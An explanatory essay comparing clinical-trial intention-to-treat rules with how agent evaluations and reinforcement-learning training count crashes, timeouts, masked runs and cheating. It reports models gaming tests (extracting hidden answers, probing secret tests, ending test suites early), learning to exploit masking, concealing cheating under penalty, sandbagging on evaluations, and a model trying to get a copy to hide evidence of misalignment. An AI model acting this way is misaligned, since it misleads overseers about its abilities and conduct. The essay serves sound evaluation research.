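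The last column reflects a more questionable exclusion rule. A language model played the user, and an audit of all 1,910 exchanges found that 11% of its decisions were wrong. Olieslagers and colleagues excluded a run only if the simulated user's error could have affected a criterion that the run failed. Passes that such errors had helped produce still counted, so the rule could only remove failures.

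Removing all exclusions for simulated-user errors changed no configuration's completion or trust rate by more than 0.8 percentage points. Excluding every run that contained any such error changed no rate by more than 2 points. Neither change affected how the configurations ranked. Fo completed 71% of its errands and the best of the three plain models completed 64%, so these exclusions can't explain the gap.

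Printing the counts also lets readers check the arithmetic. The study measured completion on 104 tasks with three runs each, which makes 312 runs per system, but it lists 313 measured runs for Claude Opus 5.5. One extra run hardly affects the result, though a reader might reasonably ask where it came from.

### METR's three answers for one model

In the 100-task example, the evaluator's choice of how to count the two tampered passes makes little difference. The score is 60% if they are failures, 62% if they are successes and 61.2% if the evaluator discards them. The effect was much larger in METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

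METR summarises a model's ability as a time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the evaluation or uses a method that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same type of harness. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. On another, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to learn about the secret tests.

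| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate of the time horizon is more than twenty times the lowest because the estimate depends heavily on the few longest tasks. Once METR discarded the cheating runs, several of those tasks had no data left. The upper end of the resulting interval was 11,400 hours, which is over five years of full-time work. Discarding the runs removes much of the evidence that the estimate needs, so it isn't a neutral compromise.

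METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Its standard rule of counting cheating runs as failures works for measuring which tasks the model completes legitimately. But the rule can understate the model's ability, because an agent that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Understating ability is the less safe error when an evaluator wants to know whether a model has become dangerous. METR therefore also relied on other benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend when it judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models.

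All three figures depend on detecting the cheating. METR (2026) said in a February progress report that it had improved the automated monitors it uses for this. If a monitor misses cheating on one long task, the estimate could shift by more than most real differences between models.

Repeating the task with the loophole closed would show more directly what the model can do. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, base a measure of score inflation on this comparison:

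gap = score with the shortcut − score on the same task without it

Suppose the evaluator closes the loopholes in the two tampered tasks and runs the agent again. It passes the first task and fails the second, so the gap is 0 for the first and 1 for the second, and the agent's honest total rises to 61 of 100. Shao and colleagues found gaps between 0.45 and 1.00 where they had a suitable comparison. Those figures cover only runs that benefited from a shortcut, so they don't show how much a benchmark's average score is inflated.

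Shao and colleagues also call a score misleading only when there is evidence that the evaluation exposed a shortcut, the agent used it, and the grader gave credit for the result. An agent keeps its score if it opens a hidden answer file but doesn't use it. The score also needs no correction if an agent copies the answers but earns no credit for them, because the copying didn't inflate it.

Some shortcuts break no rule. One task in a benchmark called AutoLab asks for an efficient sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts any list in order. The agent submitted the best published design and received full credit, though the log shows no sign that it searched for one. Shao and colleagues call the score misleading because the task was meant to test discovery. The design would still have served a user who just needed a good sorting network, so a pass can reflect useful work without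 being evidence of the ability under test.

### A flow table for runs

An evaluator can account for runs in a table, much as a clinical trial report accounts for patients in a flow diagram. Here, agent A is the one from the 100-task example. Two of its five infrastructure faults occurred before the run began. Agent B is hypothetical and rarely fails to finish.

| Stage | Agent A | Agent B |
| --- | --- | --- |
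| Assigned | 100 | 100 |
| Never started: infrastructure fault | 2 | 0 |
| Started | 98 | 100 |
| Stopped: infrastructure fault | 3 | 1 |
| Stopped: time limit | 6 | 1 |
| Stopped: refusal | 2 | 0 |
| Finished | 87 | 98 |
| Finished: honest pass | 60 | 61 |
| Finished: pass by tampering | 2 | 0 |
| Finished: failure | 25 | 37 |
| Excluded from the main analysis | 0 | 0 |
| Analysed in the main analysis | 100 | 100 |
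| Main score: honest passes | 60% | 61% |
| Range if infrastructure faults are unknown | 60% to 65% | 61% to 62% |
| Second analysis: excluded for infrastructure faults | 5 | 1 |
| Second analysis: honest passes among the rest | 60 of 95 (63.2%) | 61 of 99 (61.6%) |

If the evaluator published only the pass rate among finished runs, agent A would lead by 71.3% to 62.2%. In the main analysis, agent B is one point ahead. Excluding only the infrastructure faults, which sounds reasonable, puts agent A back in front. The two agents' ranges overlap, so these runs can't establish which agent is better, even before allowing for chance.

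Rerunning the six faulty runs would remove that uncertainty with little extra work. The table would then need rows for the number of reruns and the number that passed. For most benchmarks, a sensible main score is the number of passes without cheating divided by the number of tasks assigned, after replacing each run lost to an infrastructure fault with one valid run. The evaluator should choose this rule before seeing any results and apply it to every agent. Whoever classifies the crashes shouldn't know which agent produced them, since nearly all the judgments about causes of death in the Anturane trial favoured the drug.

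A harness already has most of the information in the table, so filling it in takes little work. The exception is the tampering row, which requires a person or a language model to examine the runs that passed. An evaluator who hasn't done that should write "not checked" in the row, because readers would take a zero to mean that someone had looked and found no tampering.

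## Can the reward that trains agents count every case?

Leaving failed runs out of an evaluation makes the published score misleading, while leaving them out of training can change the agent itself. A trainer has to choose two denominators, one for the tests within each task and one for the runs.

### Two rewards for the same tests

Suppose a trainer pays an agent for the share of tests that pass. The trainer could calculate the share in either of two ways:

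reward per executed test = tests passed ÷ tests executed

reward per listed test = listed tests passed ÷ tests on the fixed case list

In the second formula, a listed test that is missing, skipped or without a result counts as a failure. The table applies both formulas to a program with 12 tests, 8 of which pass.

| What the agent does | Reward per executed test | Reward per listed test |
| --- | --- | --- |
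| Nothing more | 8 ÷ 12 = 0.67 | 8 ÷ 12 = 0.67 |
| Repairs one failure | 9 ÷ 12 = 0.75 | 9 ÷ 12 = 0.75 |
| Skips one failing test | 8 ÷ 11 = 0.73 | 8 ÷ 12 = 0.67 |
| Skips all four failing tests | 8 ÷ 8 = 1.00 | 8 ÷ 12 = 0.67 |

Only the reward per executed test increases when an agent skips a failing test. If P of N tests pass, fixing a failure raises that reward by 1/N, while skipping one raises it by P/(N(N − 1)). The gain from skipping is therefore P/(N − 1) of the gain from fixing. That is 73% in this example, and it reaches 100% when only one failing test remains, even though the last bug is often the hardest to fix.

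Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, trained a small model to operate everyday apps by writing code, and compared two rewards based on a fixed list of tests. One was the fraction of tests passed. The other, which they preferred, was 1 if every test passed and 0 otherwise. The model solved 79.5% of the test tasks with the all-or-nothing reward and 77.7% with the fraction, a difference they consider only suggestive. Skipping a test can't increase either reward, because a missing test doesn't count as a pass.

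A faulty test does much more harm under the all-or-nothing reward than when the reward is the fraction of tests passed. Trainers usually compare runs of the same task. With the fractional reward, a test that no run can pass honestly lowers every honest run's reward by the same amount, so the comparison barely changes. With the all-or-nothing reward, the same test gives every honest run a zero. The agent then learns nothing from the task until some run finds a shortcut, and only that run gets a reward.

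Faulty tests therefore need to be removed before training starts. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team used a language model to remove tasks with unclear instructions or tests that didn't match them. Training on the remaining tasks improved results on two variants of SWE-bench and left them about the same on SWE-bench Verified.

The reward program also has to identify passes correctly. *iCoder-27B* (Yang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model to write hardware designs and programs for graphics chips. Some test programs could exit without reporting a pass or a failure. The reward program treated the absence of a failure message as success, so it rewarded runs that had ended before the checks were complete. The same fault let GenProg's empty list pass as sorted. Under the corrected rule, a hardware design earns a reward only if the test program explicitly reports a pass.

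### What does masking a run teach?

Many training recipes use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model attempts the same task several times, and the trainer uses the group's average reward as a baseline. A run's advantage is its reward minus the baseline. Trainers usually divide this by the spread of rewards in the group, which doesn't affect the advantages' signs or order. The update makes the actions in a run more likely if the run's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

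Masking a run sets its advantage to zero. The trainer must also decide whether masked runs still count towards the baseline, since excluding them changes the training objective.

To see why, let r be a run's reward, and let k be 1 if the trainer keeps the run and 0 if the trainer masks it. The success rate among kept runs is

J = E[k·r] ÷ E[k]

where E means the average over all the runs the model might produce. Let p be the probability that the model produces a given run, and let ∇ stand for the gradient, the direction in which to adjust the model to increase a quantity fastest. A standard result in reinforcement learning is that the gradient of an average E[f] is E[f·∇log p], provided that f depends only on the run. Applying this to the top and bottom of the fraction gives

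∇J = (E[k·r·∇log p] − J·E[k·∇log p]) ÷ E[k]

= the average over kept runs of (r − J)·∇log p

The last line describes what a trainer does by discarding masked runs and taking the baseline from the rest. This procedure therefore trains the model to succeed given that its run is kept. Success overall also depends on how many runs are kept:

success among all runs = share of runs kept × success among kept runs

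Training on J improves only the second factor. A model can improve that factor by turning failures into either passes or masked runs.

Suppose a model attempts a task ten times, with 5 passes, 2 failures and 3 crashes. The baseline is 0.71 if the trainer averages over the 7 runs that didn't crash, and 0.5 if it gives crashes a reward of zero and averages over all ten.

| Outcome | Crashes masked, baseline from 7 runs | Crashes masked, baseline from 10 runs | Crashes scored as failures |
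| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pass (5 runs) | +0.29 | +0.50 | +0.50 |
| Failure (2 runs) | −0.71 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Crash (3 runs) | 0 | 0 | −0.50 |

With masking, a failure is worse than a crash, which matters if the agent can cause crashes.

An agent can score better by crashing than by finishing, even when it has a good chance of success. With the baseline from 7 runs, an agent that would pass with probability q has an expected advantage of q − 0.71 if it finishes. At q = 60% that is −0.11, which is worse than the zero it gets for crashing. If the model learns to abandon its weaker runs, the success rate among the kept runs rises, and an agent then needs a higher chance of success for finishing to be worthwhile. If crashes count as failures, finishing is never worse than crashing.

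Masking crashes but keeping them in the baseline is a compromise. A failure is still worse than a crash, but the five passes gain 2.5 in total while the two failures lose only 1, so the update favours finishing on balance. If the baseline is computed from only the 7 runs that finished, the gains and losses cancel out.

### Which runs do trainers mask?

"Masking" also has a harmless meaning in agent training. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, recommends learning only from text the model wrote and masking the output of its tools. This keeps the update from reinforcing text the model didn't write, and it doesn't remove any runs.

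An influential rule for masking whole answers comes from *DAPO* (2025), a recipe for training models on mathematics. An answer that exceeds the length limit is cut off before it reaches a result, and is usually penalized even if its reasoning was sound. Masking these answers raised the model's score on a mathematics competition from 30 to 36. The published formula takes the baseline from the whole group, like the compromise in the table. The final recipe also penalizes long answers again, with a penalty that grows as an answer approaches the limit. Adding this penalty raised the score from 38 to 41.

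Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) extended the idea to coding agents. It masks any run that fills the model's context (the text it can take in at once), reaches the maximum number of steps or exceeds 20 minutes. *DeepSWE* gives two reasons for this. First, an agent can stumble on a correct fix without realising it and go on to edit unrelated files. If the tests still pass, a reward would reinforce the aimless editing too. Second, masking encourages the agent to think less at each step and take more steps.

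Both reasons are sensible, but the agent has some control over all three limits. If it is stuck, it can avoid a penalty by continuing until it runs out of steps.

Other systems treat unfinished runs differently. *ClawGym II* (2026) drops a run from both the baseline and the update if the sandbox (the isolated environment in which the agent works) explicitly fails, for example with a connection error. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) gives zero to every run that doesn't successfully submit a patch, whatever the reason. When Pu and colleagues trained a second model to repair software, they gave 0 to a patch that failed its tests and −0.2 to runs that crashed, timed out or produced no usable patch. Their scheme makes crashing worse than failing the tests, the reverse of what masking does.

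Sometimes the choice is hidden in the training library's code. Masters and colleagues found that two libraries differ when the program that calculates the reward crashes. Verifiers records a reward of zero, while TRL records a missing value before it compares the runs in a group. In the ten-run example, a zero would give each crash an advantage of −0.5. Leaving the missing values out of the average would change that to 0 and lower the advantage of each failure. A trainer who switches libraries could therefore change what the model learns without changing the tasks or the intended reward.

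### Do models exploit masking?

The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes the clearest test. Researchers trained mathematics models with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, which at first cut off about 40% of answers in their main run. They compared the three rules from the ten-run table, applying them to cut-off answers instead of crashes.

When the researchers masked cut-off answers and took the baseline from the rest, accuracy kept rising among complete answers but fell among all answers, and the model ran over the token limit increasingly often. They call this "a form of reward hacking". When they scored cut-off answers as failures, overall accuracy rose and far fewer answers ran over. The compromise produced results between these two. When they later allowed 32,000 tokens, enough for most answers to finish, all three models did equally well. Masking had brought no lasting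 benefit, so the researchers left it out of their final recipe.

As the derivation predicts, success among kept runs rises while the share of kept runs falls. This can happen without the model planning to avoid being scored, because long wrong answers go unpunished. *VL Norm* (2025) suggests the same explanation for its finding that DAPO's filter produced the longest answers of the methods compared.

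A similar pattern appeared when Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, trained models to write code in a single answer. The more cut-off answers they masked, the faster answers grew towards the length limit. When they masked all of them, performance rose quickly and then declined. They got the best results by masking only a random portion of the cut-off answers, and none that had started to repeat themselves.

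These experiments involve models that write too much, which is easier to learn than crashing a machine. The formula predicts that a coding agent will learn to cause crashes in order to be masked, but none of these studies observed this. The evidence on DeepSWE's rule is ambiguous. Together AI reports that the number of steps per run rose during training and presents this as a benefit, but it would also rise if stuck agents were learning to stall. When another team applied the rule to a coding agent that had already learned from many worked examples, the agent's reward declined until training collapsed.

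### What does it cost to count every crash as a failure?

Scoring every crash as a failure removes the incentive to crash, but it also penalises agents for faults they didn't cause, and such faults are common. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes an audit of a coding agent's early training runs, roughly 16% of which had at least one failure caused by the sandbox. The team had been adjusting the learning algorithm to fix problems that came from the environment.

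If faults were random, counting them as failures would do limited damage. Suppose a fault hits a share c of runs, whatever the agent does. A run that would have succeeded then keeps its reward with probability 1 − c. The average update, before any division by the spread of rewards, points in the same direction but is 1 − c times as large. If faults ruined 16% of runs, the training signal would be 84% as strong and noisier.

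Faults often depend on what the agent does. A long run is more likely to lose its connection, and a large test suite is more likely to run out of memory. If the trainer scores these faults as failures, careful work becomes riskier than hasty work. An agent could learn to run fewer tests because running them sometimes earns a reward of zero.

A crash may also be recorded as an ordinary result. *Avalon-M1* (2026), which reports on audits of training environments, points out that a trainer can retry or drop a lost session but will train on a false zero as if it were a real grade. The audits led to fixes for failures that ended sessions in 49 collections of environments. In 23, the problems included blocks on honest work and results hidden from the agent, so protection against cheating can also create false failures.

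Before Pu and colleagues stabilised their server, their training runs levelled off at about 47% of tasks solved. Afterwards, comparable recipes reached 73–74%. They can't tell how much of the improvement came from removing false failures and how much from losing fewer runs, so the figures don't measure the benefit of masking alone.

### Masking only faults the agent can't cause

The derivation also shows when masking is safe. If nothing the agent does affects whether a run is kept, the agent can't improve J by getting its failures masked. J is then the success rate the agent would have had without the faults, which is what the trainer wants to improve. Fergusson and colleagues set a similar condition for leaving untreated patients out of a trial.

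Pu and colleagues tried to put this into practice. Their agent can run any code, so it can cause every kind of failure that the infrastructure can. They score a run as zero if the agent writes an infinite loop or uses up its own memory. They mask a run only if the server classifies the failure as an infrastructure fault, for example when a worker process dies because another run used too much memory. The server classifies the failure before the run is scored, so a bad result can't influence the classification.

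They acknowledge that the attribution is a rule of thumb. If the agent causes a fault but the server records it as a server fault, the run isn't penalized. If the server causes a fault but records it as the agent's, good work may get a zero. They know of no exact method for attributing faults when an agent runs arbitrary code within the environment's own processes. They also didn't record how many runs they masked, and they haven't retrained the model with those runs scored as failures, which would show how much the exclusions mattered. Their results therefore show that training can work well with this rule, but they don't rule out that agents exploit it.

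A fault before the agent's first action is the easiest to certify, because the agent can't have caused it. *LEGO-RL* stops a run immediately if the set-up fails, which keeps these faults separate from later ones. For later faults, the evidence should come from a part of the system that the agent can't modify. *LEGO-RL* already controls its network restrictions this way, through a separate program with higher privileges.

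Yang and colleagues use a closed list of infrastructure errors. A run with a listed error gets another attempt at a verdict, and the trainer masks the run only if there is still no verdict. Training stops if too many runs have no verdict. Any other execution failure counts against the model, so an agent gains nothing by finding a new way to crash. However, some runs will unfairly score zero because of infrastructure errors that nobody has added to the list yet.

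The value a trainer substitutes for a missing reward can also distort the advantages. Yang and colleagues considered using the group's average. This leaves the average unchanged but makes the rewards look less spread out, so dividing by the spread exaggerates the advantages of the other runs. *Code-A1* (2026) retries a failed sandbox up to five times and then gives a zero, on the grounds that all runs in the group will have the same reward and therefore no advantage. That is true only if the fault affects the whole group. If one run loses its sandbox and another passes, the zero counts as an ordinary failure.

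The choice of tasks can also exclude cases. Yang and colleagues' system discarded tasks whose instructions exceeded a length limit. This removed few training tasks but more than two thirds of the tasks in one validation set, so the reported score covered only the tasks with the shortest instructions. Yang and colleagues restored the missing tasks by raising the limit.

Trainers could record the share of runs they mask at each stage of training. Faults outside the agent's influence shouldn't become more common as the model learns. If the share rises, and especially if it rises most on hard tasks, either the agent's behaviour is causing some of the faults or its runs have become more exposed to them. Someone should then read the masked runs before training continues.

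### Training on a check that agents can cheat

Even if every run counts, training can still reward false passes. The Qwen Team trained a model on software tasks with and without a monitor that looked for shortcuts in each run's commands, network use and edits. When the monitor found one, the trainer reduced the reward. The table shows the average results on three variants of SWE-bench.

| Result | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
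| --- | --- | --- |
| Passes with no detected shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passes with a detected shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The model trained without the monitor had the higher total pass rate, so anyone who looked only at that number would have picked the worse model. During its training, the pass rate stayed high while the share of clean passes fell sharply.

The same kind of monitor was used to apply the penalty and to identify clean passes, so some of the apparent improvement could come from shortcuts it didn't detect. The Qwen Team tried to limit this by reviewing new runs after each stage and adding any new tricks to the monitor's patterns. The patterns they describe mostly involve looking up the original fix, so the experiment is evidence about cheating in general rather than about dropped tests.

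Training a model on a check it can cheat may also make it misbehave elsewhere. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave a model documents describing ways to cheat and then trained it in some of the company's real coding environments, where those methods worked. One method ended the test program before any test had run but made the result look like a success, which excluded the whole suite. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in other settings, for example by cooperating with malicious requests and trying to sabotage code. Preventing the cheating prevented this wider misbehavior. So did telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable, although it still cheated. The researchers had taught the model the methods beforehand, so the study shows that this misbehavior can arise but not how often it does.

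OpenAI found in 2025 that penalising detected cheating can teach a model to conceal it. The Qwen Team's monitor checks an agent's actions as well as the final result, which probably makes concealment harder. An agent could still learn to make a shortcut look like ordinary work.

### Paying for an honest report

An agent that can't complete a task honestly has little reason to say so if reporting this earns no reward, and the reward can even discourage it. In Pu and colleagues' software-repair training, a run that produced no patch received −0.2 and a wrong patch received 0. An agent that correctly judged a task impossible and stopped without a patch would have scored higher by submitting a wrong one. In ImpossibleBench, the option to flag a task and stop greatly reduced GPT-5's cheating without any special reward, so rewarding reports might help further.

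Rewarding every such report would teach agents to give up. If the reward is 1 for a pass, 0 for a failure and 0.3 for a report, an agent does better by reporting any task it has less than a 30% chance of solving. Early in training, that could be most tasks. Masking the reports has the same problem as masking crashes, because an agent would gain by reporting any task where its chance of passing was below the baseline.

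A trainer could instead pay only for correct reports. One way is to mix in impossible tasks, built like those in ImpossibleBench, for which the right response is known. The rewards might look like this:

| What the agent does | Solvable task | Impossible task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passes the tests | 1 | 0 |
| Fails without a report | 0 | 0 |
| Reports that the task can't be done | −0.5 | 1 |

The penalty for a false report is meant to discourage guessing. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 20% chance that a task is impossible, and it has a 10% chance of passing if the task is solvable. Attempting the task has an expected reward of 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Without the penalty, reporting the task as impossible would have an expected reward of 0.20, so the agent would do better to give up. With the penalty of 0.5, the expected reward for reporting falls to 0.20 − 0.8 × 0.5 = −0.20, so the agent does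 better to try.

An agent could still abuse this reward. It might damage the project and then report that the task can't be done, so the trainer should check the report against the original files. It might learn to recognise the planted tasks from traces of how the trainer made them, and report only those. It might also write vague reports that fit any task. Requiring the agent to name the test and the part of the specification that contradict each other would make a report easier to check and harder to fake.

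The penalty also requires the trainer to know which tasks are solvable. An agent that honestly reported a problem with one of the many broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro would lose half a point if the trainer had labelled that task solvable. Before applying the penalty, the trainer could set aside any task where agents report the same contradiction in several runs, and have someone check the test.

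## Where does the comparison with clinical trials break down?

Trials and agent evaluations differ in at least seven ways. The lack of randomisation in agent evaluations weakens the comparison most, because the mathematical argument for counting every participant depends on randomisation. The next most important differences are that agents can adapt to the rules and that a low score isn't always the cautious one. Unequal tests, editable results, broken servers and repeatable runs matter less, partly because trial statisticians have already faced versions of these problems.

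### A test suite has no arms

Intention-to-treat analysis relies on random assignment, which, as *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* notes, leaves only the treatment, chance or lost data to explain a difference between the arms. Test suites involve no random assignment. A suite of 200 tests is a fixed list that programmers wrote over the years, mostly for the bugs they happened to think of. If 170 pass, no theorem extends that result to the rest of the program's behaviour. Clinical trials therefore don't prove the case for counting every test.

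The comparison does hold for the arithmetic, since dropping cases because of their results distorts a measurement whether or not anyone randomised. METR's time horizons are an example. METR sets the length of a task by averaging only the successful human attempts. When the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) took the failed attempts into account in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the models' horizons rose by 28–47%. Presumably the successful times understate the difficulty of tasks that many people fail. The estimated doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every variation, so the omission matters much more for a claim about one model than for the trend.

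Evaluators also need randomisation less than doctors do, because they can give two agents exactly the same tasks. A patient usually gets only one treatment, so a trial has to compare groups of patients who are roughly alike. Evaluators lose this advantage if they exclude each agent's crashes from its score, because the scores then cover different tasks.

The full argument for intention-to-treat applies again when researchers assign tasks at random. Suppose a company has 400 bug reports and randomly gives 200 to an agent with its usual instructions and 200 to the same agent with new ones. The new instructions don't help, and the agent fixes 120 bugs in each arm. But they make the agent run more programs at once, and it runs out of memory on 30 of the harder bugs. If the company drops those 30 runs, the new instructions appear to raise the success rate from 60% to 70.6% (120 of 170). Intention-to-treat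 corrects this error, as it does for the useless pill, by counting all 200 runs in each arm.

### Patients don't train against the analysis plan

A patient who stops taking a drug because of nausea isn't trying to influence how a statistician will classify the case. Some patients hide skipped doses, but nobody trains them over thousands of rounds on the trial's result, as developers can train a coding agent on its checks. The people with a motive to bias a trial's result are usually the researchers and the company, and fixing the rules in advance mainly constrains them.

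An agent can adapt to a rule even if the evaluator applies it faithfully. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, point out that any task precise enough to serve as a benchmark is also precise enough to optimise for. The same is true of exclusion rules. A rule that drops every run that exhausts its memory prevents the evaluator from making excuses afterwards, but training under that rule can make such runs more common, as with masking. The usual reply is to allow exclusions only for events the agent can't cause, which is a good reply where someone can reliably identify those events.

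Counting every case doesn't help with an agent that fails on purpose. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI models, includes this in its definition of deception and gives the example of a model that detects an evaluation and underperforms. A complete count would record each of those failures accurately and still understate what the model can do.

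*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues that this limit is built into behavioural testing. An agent that can draw every distinction its evaluator draws can answer exactly as a weaker system would. Pressing the agent harder doesn't reveal this, though a more discerning evaluator might. Behavioural tests therefore put a lower bound on what a model can do, but no upper bound unless the model cooperates.

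A fall in recorded side effects would rarely make anyone running a drug trial suspect concealment, but a fall in recorded misbehaviour by AI models might. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, it saw the model reason about the evaluation environment, and OpenAI reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR found it reassuring that people had caught such behaviour. It could become more concerned if future models showed much less of it, because they might have learned to evade detection.

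This objection has the weakest reply of all, but evaluators can at least test their own procedure. In guidelines published in 2024, METR suggested using a "password-locked" model, which researchers have trained to act less capable unless it sees a certain password. If the evaluation produces the same score with and without the password, it can recover at least that kind of hidden ability. METR didn't think this test needed to be a hard requirement, and the evaluation might still miss abilities that a model had learned to hide in some other way.

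### When a low score is the dangerous mistake

Trial statisticians often accept a method that underestimates a treatment's benefit. In a trial meant to show that a new treatment is better, patients who skip it make the two arms look more alike, and *Statistical Considerations for Trials in Adjuvant Treatment of Colorectal Cancer* describes that bias as appropriately conservative. Scoring an agent's unfinished runs as failures has the same appeal. The developer can't gain by it, and a customer who relies on the score may find that the agent performs better than expected.

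Counting crashes as failures keeps a developer from overstating its model's abilities in advertising. But when an evaluator is testing whether a model could carry out a cyberattack, the same rule makes it look safer than it is, which helps the developer argue that the model needs no extra safeguards.

This reversal also occurs in medicine, in non-inferiority trials. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* explains that researchers choose a margin in advance and then try to show that the new treatment is not worse than the standard one by that much. They succeed only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies on the acceptable side of the margin.

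Suppose 10% of patients die on a standard drug and 20% on a new one, and the largest acceptable increase is 6 percentage points. The new drug should fail. But suppose a quarter of the patients in each arm, otherwise like the rest, take the other arm's drug. The death rates become 12.5% and 17.5%, a gap of 5 points. With enough patients, the worse drug would pass an intention-to-treat analysis.

The traditional advice was therefore to add a per-protocol analysis, which *A clinician's guide to the assessment and interpretation of noninferiority trials* calls the more conservative choice in this setting, though it isn't always. *Applying the Estimands Framework to Non‐Inferiority Trials* (Morgan, White and colleagues, 2025) re-examines TOPPS, a trial in people with blood cancers. The trial compared giving platelets whenever a patient's count fell too low with giving them only after signs of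 bleeding. Doctors were willing to accept up to 15 percentage points more patients with a bleed.

| Analysis of TOPPS | Extra patients with a bleed | 90% confidence interval | Within the 15-point margin? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intention-to-treat | 8.4 points | 1.7 to 15.2 | No |
| Per-protocol | 4.5 points | −3.0 to 12.0 | Yes |

The per-protocol analysis was the more lenient one. Morgan and colleagues think this is probably because it excluded a much higher proportion of the patients who bled in the group not given routine platelets than in the other group. Bai, Komorowski and colleagues (2021) make a similar point about antibiotics in a systematic review, *Intention-to-treat analysis may be more conservative than per protocol analysis*. So even when excluding cases is supposed to be the more cautious choice, it can't be relied on to be.

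METR's 2024 guidelines reverse the rule for agents. METR wanted to measure what a model could do after a moderate amount of further improvement, since someone who stole the model, or a user with a clever prompt, might get more out of it. The evaluator sorts failures into three kinds. "Spurious" failures have an easy fix and don't reflect ability. They include refusals and every infrastructure bug. "Real" failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult concept, have no obvious fix. "Tradeoffs" have an easy fix for one task that might cause trouble on another, as when an agent checks its work so carefully that it runs out of budget.

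A real failure counts as a failure if it remains after a good-faith attempt to improve the agent on practice tasks. For a spurious failure, the evaluator may fix the problem and either rerun the task or let the agent continue, or may count the run as a success. The evaluator may treat tradeoffs the same way. Under the guidelines, excluding or repeating runs at the evaluator's discretion should never lower the total score, and a significantly lower score after such changes is evidence of gaming.

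METR's recommendations are stricter about discounting spurious successes than spurious failures, because a developer could make a model look harmless by explaining away what it had managed to do. An evaluator should alter and rerun a task with a suspect success only if the code has a clear bug, or if people who try the task again find it significantly easier than before. This protects against the removal of passes, whereas Ciba-Geigy's analysis of Anturane needed protection against the removal of deaths. METR hadn't yet carried out a full evaluation this way when it made these recommendations, which it called "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses".

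The choice makes a large difference to the score of the agent that passed 60 of 100 tasks honestly. Counting its 5 infrastructure faults and 2 refusals as successes gives it 67 passes, and counting its 6 timeouts as well gives it 73. If the evaluator had decided beforehand that a score of 70 would be dangerous, they couldn't rule out the danger, because the usual score is well below 70 but 73 is above it.

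Morgan and colleagues recommend defining two estimands for trials with deviations that might or might not happen in ordinary practice. One is the treatment's effect with the deviations included, and the other is the effect it would have had without them. Ideally, researchers declare the new treatment acceptable only if both analyses agree. A safety evaluator could likewise require both the strict and the generous score to fall below the threshold.

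### How do evaluators rule out an ability now?

Even 73 wouldn't be an upper limit, because some of the 25 ordinary failures might pass with more time or better tools. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK's AI Security Institute found that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the leading models' estimated time horizon on cybersecurity tasks (the length of task they complete 80% of the time) from about 2 hours to 14. Models completed one simulated attack, which would take an expert about 20 hours, only when they had at least 30 million tokens.

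Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts off the hardest ones first. AISI now tests models at several token limits and checks whether the score has stopped rising. If it is still rising at the highest limit, AISI treats the result as a lower bound. This is more informative than scoring every timeout as a failure or every timeout as a success, though it takes more compute.

Developers can also remove refusals. In one test, Anthropic used a "helpful-only" variant of Claude Opus 5.5, with reduced safety training, to measure how well the model could run a simulated covert influence campaign. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), companies that sign the EU code must use methods that minimise "under-elicitation", the failure to draw out abilities that a model has.

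Still, tests may be too easy to find the limits of a model's abilities. In June, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on its abilities, but couldn't get one. METR still judged the model likely unable to fully and reliably automate research projects of several weeks, based partly on the trend across earlier models and a small amount of information from Anthropic. For Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) was again uncertain but thought full automation of AI research unlikely, and again used the developer's information as well as its own tests. By late November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities were also getting harder to measure.

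*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concluded that tests were not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful ability, and that still seems right. The best reply to this objection is that a full record of the runs lets a safety evaluator recalculate the score under the opposite assumptions, which is impossible if someone has already thrown the crashes away. This answers only part of the objection, because the method's supporters can no longer claim that one way of counting is cautious for everybody.

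### One test can outweigh a hundred

A trial that counts deaths gives each death equal weight, but some software tests matter much more than others. Suppose an agent's program passes 199 of 200 tests, and the one it fails checks that a stranger can't log in without a password. Nobody should release that program, even though its score of 99.5% is accurate and leaves out no tests.

A total can also hide rare damage when only a few tasks lead to it. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) counted how many of 20 tasks led agents to cause damage. The number fell from 7 for a small Llama model to 1 for Claude Opus 4.6, although these models differ in much more than ability. Even on those tasks, agents don't cause damage on every run. If one task in 20 goes wrong in a fifth of its runs, damage occurs in only 1% of all runs. An evaluator who tries each task once has an 80% chance of seeing no damage, and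 ten tries per task would cut that to about 11%.

Evaluators could give important tests more weight:

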